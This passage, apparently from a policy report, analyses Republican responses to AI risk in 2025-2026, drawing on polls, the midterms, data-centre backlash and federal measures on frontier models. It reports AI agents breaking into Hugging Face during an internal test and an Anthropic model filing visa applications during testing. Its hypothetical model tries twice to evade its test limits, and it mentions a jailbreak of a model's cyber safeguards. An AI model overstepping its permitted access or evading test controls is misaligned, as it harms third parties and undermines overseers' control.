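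Most of the names that surfaced in September were different. They included Thom Tillis, Ralph Norman, Jeff Van Drew and Nick Langworthy in the canvass, and Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, who signed the House letter with Obernolte. Kennedy had spoken before, but not about AI escaping control. The breach is the obvious explanation, and a good one for the House letter, whose signers cited the summer's incidents.

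But seven weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, and most of the new voices came in the week after he resigned. The summer recess explains part of the gap, because reporters had few members to stop in the corridors. Members could still act during the recess, however. Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned and four days before Congress returned. He may have spent August preparing it, but the date suggests the resignation at least hurried him.

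Polls taken before and after the breach also suggest that it did little by itself to alarm Republican voters. In a YouGov (2026) poll taken between 29 May and 1 June, 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. When YouGov (2026) asked again between 25 and 27 July, days after the disclosure, the figure was 56 percent. Part of that fall may be chance, since a single party's share of a sample is small, and many people had probably not heard of the breach by then.

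Earlier warnings from executives had not been enough to cause the shift either. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but no wave of Republican statements like that of September 2026 followed. The most likely explanation for the later wave is that the breach gave members something to cite, while Coxon and Amodei gave reporters a reason to ask them about the danger. Trump then called the danger a hoax, and members had to say whether they agreed with him.

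The dates don't show how much each of these mattered. Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay, Congress returned and Trump posted, all within a week and about seven weeks before the election. Anything a senator said on 15 September came after all four events and shortly before the election. Dates can rule out an event as a cause when the statement came first, as Hawley's bill came before the breach, but they can't show that an event influenced someone who spoke after it. The reasons members gave are better evidence, although politicians tend to pick the reason that sounds best.

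### Republican voters were already worried

Many Republican voters already feared AI in 2023, so that fear alone cannot explain a change in 2026. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) covers a YouGov survey of 1,001 people in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI. Three in four Republicans, the same share as Democrats, believed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

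Republican voters were already worried about losing control of AI before the breach. In a poll that ended on 2 March 2026, 58 percent of them were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52 percent of all voters and 61 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. Few Republican officials mentioned this risk at the time.

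Many Republicans wanted rules, too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65 percent, including a majority of Republicans, said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. That March, Napolitan News Service (2026) tested Ted Cruz's favourite argument by asking 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might allow a country like China to lead. A plurality of Republicans, 48 percent, said limited regulation was the bigger risk.

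The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025, and just under two-thirds wanted developers to hold off on superintelligence until they had proved it safe (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published the results.

The most widely quoted poll came after the uproar. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It asked whether AI was developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Overall, 64 percent said too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of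 Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too fast.

The 64 percent total was close to earlier results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent in February, and YouGov's totals were 65 percent around the start of June and 63 percent in late July. These polls show no sign that the breach, the resignation and the executives' warnings changed how Americans as a whole felt about the pace of AI.

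"Too fast" also covers several complaints. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned *The Terminator*. On another question in the poll, closer to loss of control, about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But the question included no trade-off, and few people would object to human control until they were told what they would have to give up for it.

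Later polls also show a wide gap between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a survey taken in the week after Trump's posts, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one that Ipsos ran for ABC News and the *Washington Post*.

| When | What respondents said | Republicans | Democrats | Reported by |
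|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten human existence | About 75% | About 75% | Axios |
| 29 May to 1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% | YouGov |
| 25 to 27 July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 56% | 68% | YouGov |
| 18 to 21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 29% | 53% | YouGov |
| 24 to 28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% | Labow |
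| October 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction | 24% | 40% | The Pulse of NH |

Only the two YouGov questions about pace are similar enough to compare directly, and the gap between the parties on them grew from 5 points to 12. Still, the wider pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republican officials were responding to a surge of fear among their voters. Republican voters may have been following Trump by late September, though YouGov's gap had already widened in July, before he used the word "hoax".

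Republican voters did give these officials room to disagree with the president. A London research firm polled 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September and sorted them by their 2024 vote. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives answers that add up to 61 percent of those on the right seeing at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. They split almost evenly on what to do, with 44 percent for a pause in development and 40 percent for carrying on. A Republican who demanded a pause would therefore have annoyed nearly as many of these voters as he pleased, but few would have objected if he called the risks real and asked for a "light touch", as John Thune did.

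### The election and the data centres

Republican leaders accused Democrats of stoking alarm about AI because an election was near, and the Republicans who joined in may have had the same motive. That is unlikely for most of the senators, since Kennedy does not face voters until 2028, Hawley and Kevin Cramer do not until 2030, and Tillis was retiring. It is more plausible in the House, where every seat was on the ballot, and especially for Fitzpatrick, whose suburban Philadelphia district both parties can win. But some interest outlasted the campaign. In November Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from a safe seat in Texas, became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats. More than two dozen House members had joined by the start of December, Lau and colleagues reported.

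The Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Republicans' statements in September came before this result, so it cannot have caused them, though fear of such a loss could have.

The strongest evidence that AI hurt Republicans at the polls comes from exit polls. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 56 percent of voters in NBC News's exit poll called data centres either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23 percent) or a "major" factor (33 percent). They mention only data centres, but Crowell & Moring and Lau and colleagues describe the item as "AI and data centers".

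On either description, the figure doesn't distinguish fear of AI from anger about electricity bills. Suppose one voter fears rogue agents, and another has never heard of Hugging Face but is angry that her power bill has risen since a data centre opened nearby. Both would answer "major factor". To separate the two concerns, a pollster would need to ask about the technology and the data centres in different questions.

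Voters were angry about electricity bills before the breach. Electricity costs were a leading issue in the November 2025 elections, when Georgia voted two Republicans off the commission that regulates utilities. Georgia Power had raised its bills six times in two years, to an average of $175 a month, according to AP's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). Data centres were only one of several reasons bills were rising there and elsewhere, along with the cost of repairing and protecting the grid.

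The ballot measures of 2026 offer a partial check, because they were about construction and not the dangers of AI models. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures limiting data centres, including a ban on building them in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Others passed in Kansas and North Dakota, which usually vote Republican. Opposition to data centres was evidently strong enough to win almost anywhere, so the exit poll could have reached 56 percent even if few voters were afraid of AI models.

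The measures don't show why people voted for them. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo had asked 1,000 adults about data centres that August, and 65 percent opposed having one in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent a general distrust of AI or the industry, and 10 percent utility costs. Distrust of AI was therefore a motive for only a minority, and it covers more than fear of losing control of AI.

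Attitudes to AI and to data centres are still connected. CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. This could be because doubts about AI turn people against data centres, or because a noisy data centre makes people doubt AI.

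Data centres led some Republicans to change position, but did little to make them talk about losing control of AI. Earlier in 2026 the party's Senate campaign committee warned that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, who lost his Ohio seat to Sherrod Brown. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had boasted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He also lost. These cases show that when AI threatens their seats, Republicans change position on power, water and permits, which they can do without mentioning superintelligence.

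AI was not the main reason the party lost. CBS News (2026) attributed the result mostly to the economy and to disapproval of Trump, including his tariffs, immigration enforcement and military action against Iran. Republicans who blame data centres for the defeat may push for limits on them, but many of the losing candidates would probably have lost anyway.

### Money and organised pressure

The largest early sum of industry money backed fewer AI rules. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future with commitments of more than $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates in both parties who favour AI safeguards. Both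 sides could raise more before November.

Donations do not seem to have decided what Republicans said about AI, since the bigger fund did not keep them quiet. Money may better explain why so few of them turned their concerns into votes, because companies might lose a great deal of money from a law but none from a hallway remark. That is hard to prove, because many Republicans dislike regulation regardless of who funds them. Rand Paul, who blocked Kennedy's kill switch bill, has opposed new federal rules on most industries throughout his career. Corporate influence is clearer on chips, where Nvidia's lobbying helped remove Jim Banks's measure from the 2025 defence bill.

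Groups campaigning for limits on AI have less money, and some started too late to explain what happened in September. A group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, CityNews reported. The Alliance for Secure AI was already active and has closer ties to the Republican Party. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, managed Senator John Cornyn's 2014 campaign. He told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stood for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI, for rising energy prices and for the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs".

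Many Republicans are receptive to the complaint about oligarchs. In a December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 74 percent of Republicans agreed that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, and only 18 percent trusted the companies to give safety enough priority. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports Democratic figures of 81 and 8 percent. Hawley appeals to the same distrust in his case against the companies.

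Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has carried the populist case furthest. In October 2025 he and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. On 15 September 2026, the day after Trump's "hoax" posts, he and Senator Bernie Sanders headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

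Bannon and his allies were therefore campaigning well before the breach, at about the time that Greene opposed the moratorium on state laws and Hawley introduced his testing bill. Greene and Hawley both belonged to the party's populist wing, whose hostility to large technology companies probably explains their early interest better than any incident does. It explains much less about Thune, Tillis or Fitzpatrick, who have few ties to that wing and spoke up only after the summer.

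Religious conservatives have raised mostly different concerns. Robert Maginnis of the Family Research Council, a Christian lobbying group, told The Washington Stand, the group's news site, that AI promised "tremendous benefits" but raised questions about privacy, employment, human autonomy, national security and "the future of human relationships". Pope Leo XIV made a similar appeal in his encyclical on AI. YouGov found that 83 percent of Americans agreed with his claim that AI does not know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, when it was presented without his name. Only 22 percent agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die. The religious argument can reach far more people, but somebody persuaded by it might want limits on chatbots for children without seeing a need to test whether a frontier model can escape.

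## What the executive branch has done

The Trump administration's AI orders bind federal agencies, but most of their provisions for AI companies are voluntary. The main exception came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models.

### Orders to agencies in 2025

In January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 to remove Biden's AI measures. The order placed no requirements on companies, and Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that the administration began by giving them "a relatively free hand". The order's central sentence gives three purposes for AI dominance: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, quotes that sentence in its AI strategy. National security later became the administration's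 usual reason for testing models.

The order called for an action plan, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Most of the plan is about building data centres faster, exporting American technology and cutting regulation, but two passages deal with dangers from the models themselves.

America's AI Action Plan concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. This is a serious problem where lives are at stake. The plan recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on ways to control AI systems, and on making them harder to trick. It gives reliability in defence and similar work as the reason and does not discuss an AI takeover. The same research would still help with a system that was working against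 its developer, because people need to find a fault before they can correct it.

In the other passage, the plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new national security risks. Its two examples, help with cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, are both forms of catastrophic misuse. The plan recommends that CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work with the developers to test for these risks.

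The plan does not bind AI companies. It only recommends actions to federal agencies and provides no money, so the research depended on existing budgets and on Congress. It comes closest to a firm rule when it calls for institutions that take federal research funds to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it on 3 June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He made it the industry's main contact in government and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on security flaws in foreign systems. That autumn, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to hijack than leading American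 ones. The old institute had also tested for dangerous capabilities, so much of its work probably continued under the new name.

CAISI cannot require companies to hand over models, so it relies on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, under Biden. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, as having also agreed by June 2026 to submit new models before release.

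### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. By then, Trump's officials were considering whether the government should vet such models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the order would have made vetting mandatory. Under a later draft, the government would have requested 90 days of access, but Trump abandoned it in May. On 2 June he signed a version under which the government requests up to 30 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the order as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

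The official text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of government computers and form a clearinghouse in which the Treasury, security agencies and willing companies would share information about software flaws and fix them. It gave them 60 days to design a classified way of measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it.

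The order uses softer language for developers, who "would be able to" ask whether a model is covered by the framework, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the government could see a model well before the public does. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, worried that officials could use the choice against companies that had quarrelled with the administration.

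The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The order's threshold measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that ignored its developer's instructions, would fall outside it unless the model was also skilled at hacking. The Action Plan had called for CAISI to lead on testing, but the order does not name it. CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role, and the NSA makes the key decision.

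The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement, so officials can't cite that section as their authority for one. The clause doesn't stop them from relying on another law, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have. News reports often say that the order rules out mandatory licensing, which overstates the clause.

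The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That may lead to more cases, but breaking into computers was already a crime.

Trump signed a second directive that week, the national security memorandum NSPM-11. It orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The rule matters because, a month earlier, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) records. The rule protects soldiers from a company switching off a tool during an operation, but it also means that if a model behaves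 in unintended ways, the supplier, which knows it best, needs permission to turn it off.

Klare reads the two June directives as a move to a "more cautious, custodial stance". Both are custodial, since each gives the government more say over the most capable models, but the first is more cautious than the second.

### The licence demand to Anthropic

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including inside the United States. Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei to set out the requirement and threatened criminal and civil penalties. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) dates the notice to 12 June and identifies its basis as the Export Administration Regulations, which govern sales abroad of goods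 and technology with military uses.

Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from carrying out cyber tasks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the information to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on. The concern was therefore that hackers would misuse the model.

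The letter applied only to foreigners, but late the same day Anthropic cut off everyone's access to both models. The company called the demand disproportionate and said that if the government held the whole industry to this standard, new releases would essentially stop.

The dispute lasted a little over two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and extended that access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Days later Commerce lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported Lutnick's announcement that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

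A cabinet secretary's approval of a model is hard to tell apart from the preclearance that the June order disclaimed. The approval and the order are legally compatible because Lutnick relied on export law, which the order left unchanged. Whether export law reaches that far is unsettled. Reddie points out that it was designed for goods, software and technical information crossing a border. A frontier model stays on computers in the United States while people abroad send it questions over the internet, and it is unclear when that amounts to an export.

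The episode is the best evidence of what the administration can do when alarmed. One letter took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours. But Commerce published no standard that a company could have met in advance, and it acted on a report from a competitor's researcher, which is not a dependable way to find problems.

### The pre-release review

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and the White House briefed companies on it in the following days. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. By the second week of September, the White House still had not released the document publicly. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White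 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

One review is publicly known because OpenAI disclosed it. Sam Altman said in early September that the company had submitted Astra, its most powerful model at the time, and called the process "productive". He did not say whether the reviewers had found anything or whether OpenAI had changed the model in response. Reviews reportedly cover only the leading products of American developers and leave out cheaper systems.

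The secrecy drew a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. It argues that there is little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the real use of the review is to give the government a head start on new cyber weapons and defences, which a government would want to keep private.

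That is a fair defence of a briefing for the NSA but a weaker one of a safety review, which is how both the administration and OpenAI have presented the testing. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an evaluation is worth having because it gives outsiders a second opinion on a company's claims, and that officials could withhold details that would help attackers and publish the rest. Test questions do need to stay secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, but it is harder to see how the definition of a covered model or a list of participating companies would help a hacker.

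The Biden administration obtained voluntary promises to test models in 2023, and Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security* treats the review as a continuation of them with more emphasis on cybersecurity. The review was harder to refuse, however, because a company considering it in August 2026 knew that the official making the request had taken Anthropic's products offline in June. The order itself doesn't connect the review to that action.

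### The accord of 29 September

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a meeting with Trump. The accord, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Companies do not have to publish what their auditors find (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*).

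The accord had no timetable for some of its main controls until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, attended for xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced these dates afterwards:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
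- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance.

As of early December, the accord had produced a schedule but no published audit. The White House said the controls should monitor the models' alignment and make sure that they do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which describes the Hugging Face breach quite well. Executive Order 14409 has no similar provision, so the administration's most direct response to the loss of control over AI agents is in the accord, which is unenforceable.

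The outside auditors could still help. An auditor with full access might notice within a day what OpenAI missed for a week. But each company hires its own auditor, and the accord lets it keep a bad report private. Financial auditors are also hired by the companies they examine, but their reports on listed companies are public and a regulator inspects their work.

The promises might indirectly carry some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised outside audits it didn't have would risk an FTC case. Such a case would punish the false claim about safety, and a company could avoid one by making fewer claims.

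### Clayton's Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and government personnel chief Scott Kupor. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Ferguson as leading the group with Clayton.

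Trump said the Force would coordinate federal work to keep America in the lead and protect all Americans' interests, and would consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations. Mint's opinion piece *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes a more specific task, developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". Such plans would be useful after an incident like the one in July, when it was not obvious which part of the government should take charge.

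The Force acted before it had formally adopted a charter. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while it was being tested. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported on 13 October that this prompted the group's first "action". The applications presumably did far less harm than the attack on Hugging Face, but this time the government was affected.

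*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the charter followed two days later. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the Force had told AI companies to report incidents and had warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days began with the charter, they end in mid-February 2027.

The Force is a presidential task force with no powers from Congress, so it can't fine anyone for staying silent, even though that warning reads like an order. Some of its members come from agencies that can do more. The FTC, for instance, can require a company to answer questions about its practices and take the company to court if it refuses.

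The Justice Department announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, under a memorandum dated 13 October. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases on AI, write guidance for prosecutors and deal with Clayton's group. The memorandum calls for protecting American leadership in AI from foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. These threats all involve people misusing AI, and an AI agent that commits a crime nobody asked for does not fit neatly among them. The memorandum also calls for any new rules to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

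### The talks with China

At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about the technology. Neither is a treaty, which would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and neither requires companies to do anything.

The channel would matter most if an incident like the Hugging Face breach had a foreign victim. If agents from an American company's test broke into a Chinese electricity grid, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and a call from Washington might prevent a dangerous mistake. But Washington would depend on the company to notice and report the breach, and a delay like OpenAI's in July would make the call about a week late.

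By early December the American side had reported only one point of substance, that the leaders wanted humans to take part in major military decisions involving AI. Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower version in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new version covers more decisions but is vaguer, since "take part" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan that a machine has written.

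The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November could range from warning each other about incidents, which the channel already allows for, to limits on the systems each country builds. Trump mentioned no way for either country to check that the other was keeping to such limits. The governments have not published terms, so for now the phrase is only Trump's description of a conversation he took part in.

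### A dangerous model, step by step

Suppose an American company tests a finished model and finds that it can break into a hospital's network without human help, and that it twice tried to get around the test's limits. The model is still on the company's own computers, and the company wants to release it next month. The table shows what federal officials could do under the measures described above.

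| Step | Can the government compel it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Washington about the test results | No, it can request this | The review framework and the Force's call for incident reports |
| Hand over the model for up to 30 days | No, it can request this | Executive Order 14409 or an agreement with CAISI |
| Let an outside auditor examine the model | No, and only signatories have promised it | The September accord |
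| Keep the model from foreign users and staff | Yes, unless a court disagrees | Export control law |
| Keep the model from American users | Not directly | An export order may have this effect |
| Stop training or using the model internally | No | None of these measures gives this power |

The first row matters because officials may have no reason to use the powers they do have if the company keeps the results to itself. They learned of the jailbreak from Amazon in June only because Fable 5 was already on sale and outsiders could try it, which they can't do with an unreleased model.

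If the company does report the results, or an employee leaks them, Commerce could send a letter like the one to Anthropic. The company could then try to serve only Americans, but it would have to check every user's nationality and deny its foreign staff access to the models. Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of users, shut the models down instead. A company with a few large American customers might find the checks manageable and go ahead despite the letter. It could also ask a judge to decide whether export law applies.

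Officials can also put pressure on a company by refusing to buy its model. The Pentagon went further with Anthropic earlier in 2026 by labelling it a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Such pressure works best on a company that wants military business. Reddie also mentions the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, but it would be an awkward fit for a fault in an American model on American computers. Trump could also try the Defense Production Act, but he would be reviving the Biden reporting requirement that he revoked.

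These measures do little about the last row of the table. A Commerce letter could keep foreign employees away from the model. Lutnick's evidently did, because he had to exempt Anthropic's foreign staff when he eased the restrictions. But the American staff could still test the model, train it further or use it to write the code for its successor. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a ban on releasing the models would not have prevented the attack.

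## Republican governors and the fight over state AI laws

State legislatures can require developers to disclose how they handle dangerous models, which none of those federal measures does. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, and Republican governors resisted. It was the party's first large split over AI. The two sides argued mostly about who should write the rules and about familiar harms such as fake sexual images, and few people on either side mentioned superintelligence or loss of control.

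### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans passed Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the text quoted in MacKenzie's *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*, states and cities would have had to freeze any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems" or automated decision systems. An automated decision system can be ordinary software that ranks job applicants or prices insurance, so the freeze would have covered far more than chatbots and frontier models. The House offered no federal rules to replace the state ones.

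Some House members voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted she had done so, and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah said several members had told his team the same, Deseret News (2025) reported. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, 130 Republican state legislators, 129 Democrats and one independent signed a letter asking the Senate to remove the moratorium.

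The Senate's milder version would only have barred states that regulated AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Some Republican senators still disliked it because their states had AI laws they valued and because it put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

On 27 June, 17 of the country's 27 Republican governors wrote to John Thune and Mike Johnson. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the effort. The other signers governed six southern states (Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Tennessee), five midwestern states (Iowa, Missouri, Nebraska and the two Dakotas) and five western states (Alaska, Idaho, Montana, Utah and Wyoming). The signers included the governors of Thune's and Johnson's own states. Ron DeSantis of Florida, who later campaigned for state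 AI rules of his own, did not sign.

In their letter, the Republican governors (2025) backed "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" and the rest of the bill, but objected to losing laws their states already had. Arkansas had rules on copyright, on using people's likenesses without consent, and on AI-made sexual images of real people, especially children. Utah required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI. The governors complained that the moratorium would suspend such protections for ten years while everyone waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. That was true of the House's version, but the Senate's would have let a state keep its laws by giving up the money.

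The governors expected AI to alter "our industries, jobs, and ways of life" and wanted to protect people from its misuse. They did not mention superintelligence or a system that escapes human control.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose governor had also signed, first negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, a version that would have lasted five years. Cruz said it protected children and creative artists and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Blackburn abandoned it on 30 June. She said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children online and for privacy, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation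 Moratorium From Bill*.

That evening she joined Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep the moratorium, and Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium three days later. Sanders called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors".

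### Reading the 99 to 1 vote

Although this was a roll call on a single AI provision, it is poor evidence that senators were worried about superintelligence.

The senators who led the effort to strike the AI moratorium raised concerns other than the risks of advanced AI. Blackburn spoke of protecting children, artists and conservatives. Cantwell cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in a Senate Commerce Committee release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Greene had come closer to the risks of advanced AI when she said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, but as a House member she had no vote on the amendment.

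The margin also exaggerates how much senators disliked the moratorium. Once Blackburn dropped the compromise, the amendment was going to pass, so a senator who favoured preemption had nothing to gain by voting against child protection laws. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, many of the 99 would have accepted a five-year moratorium hours earlier.

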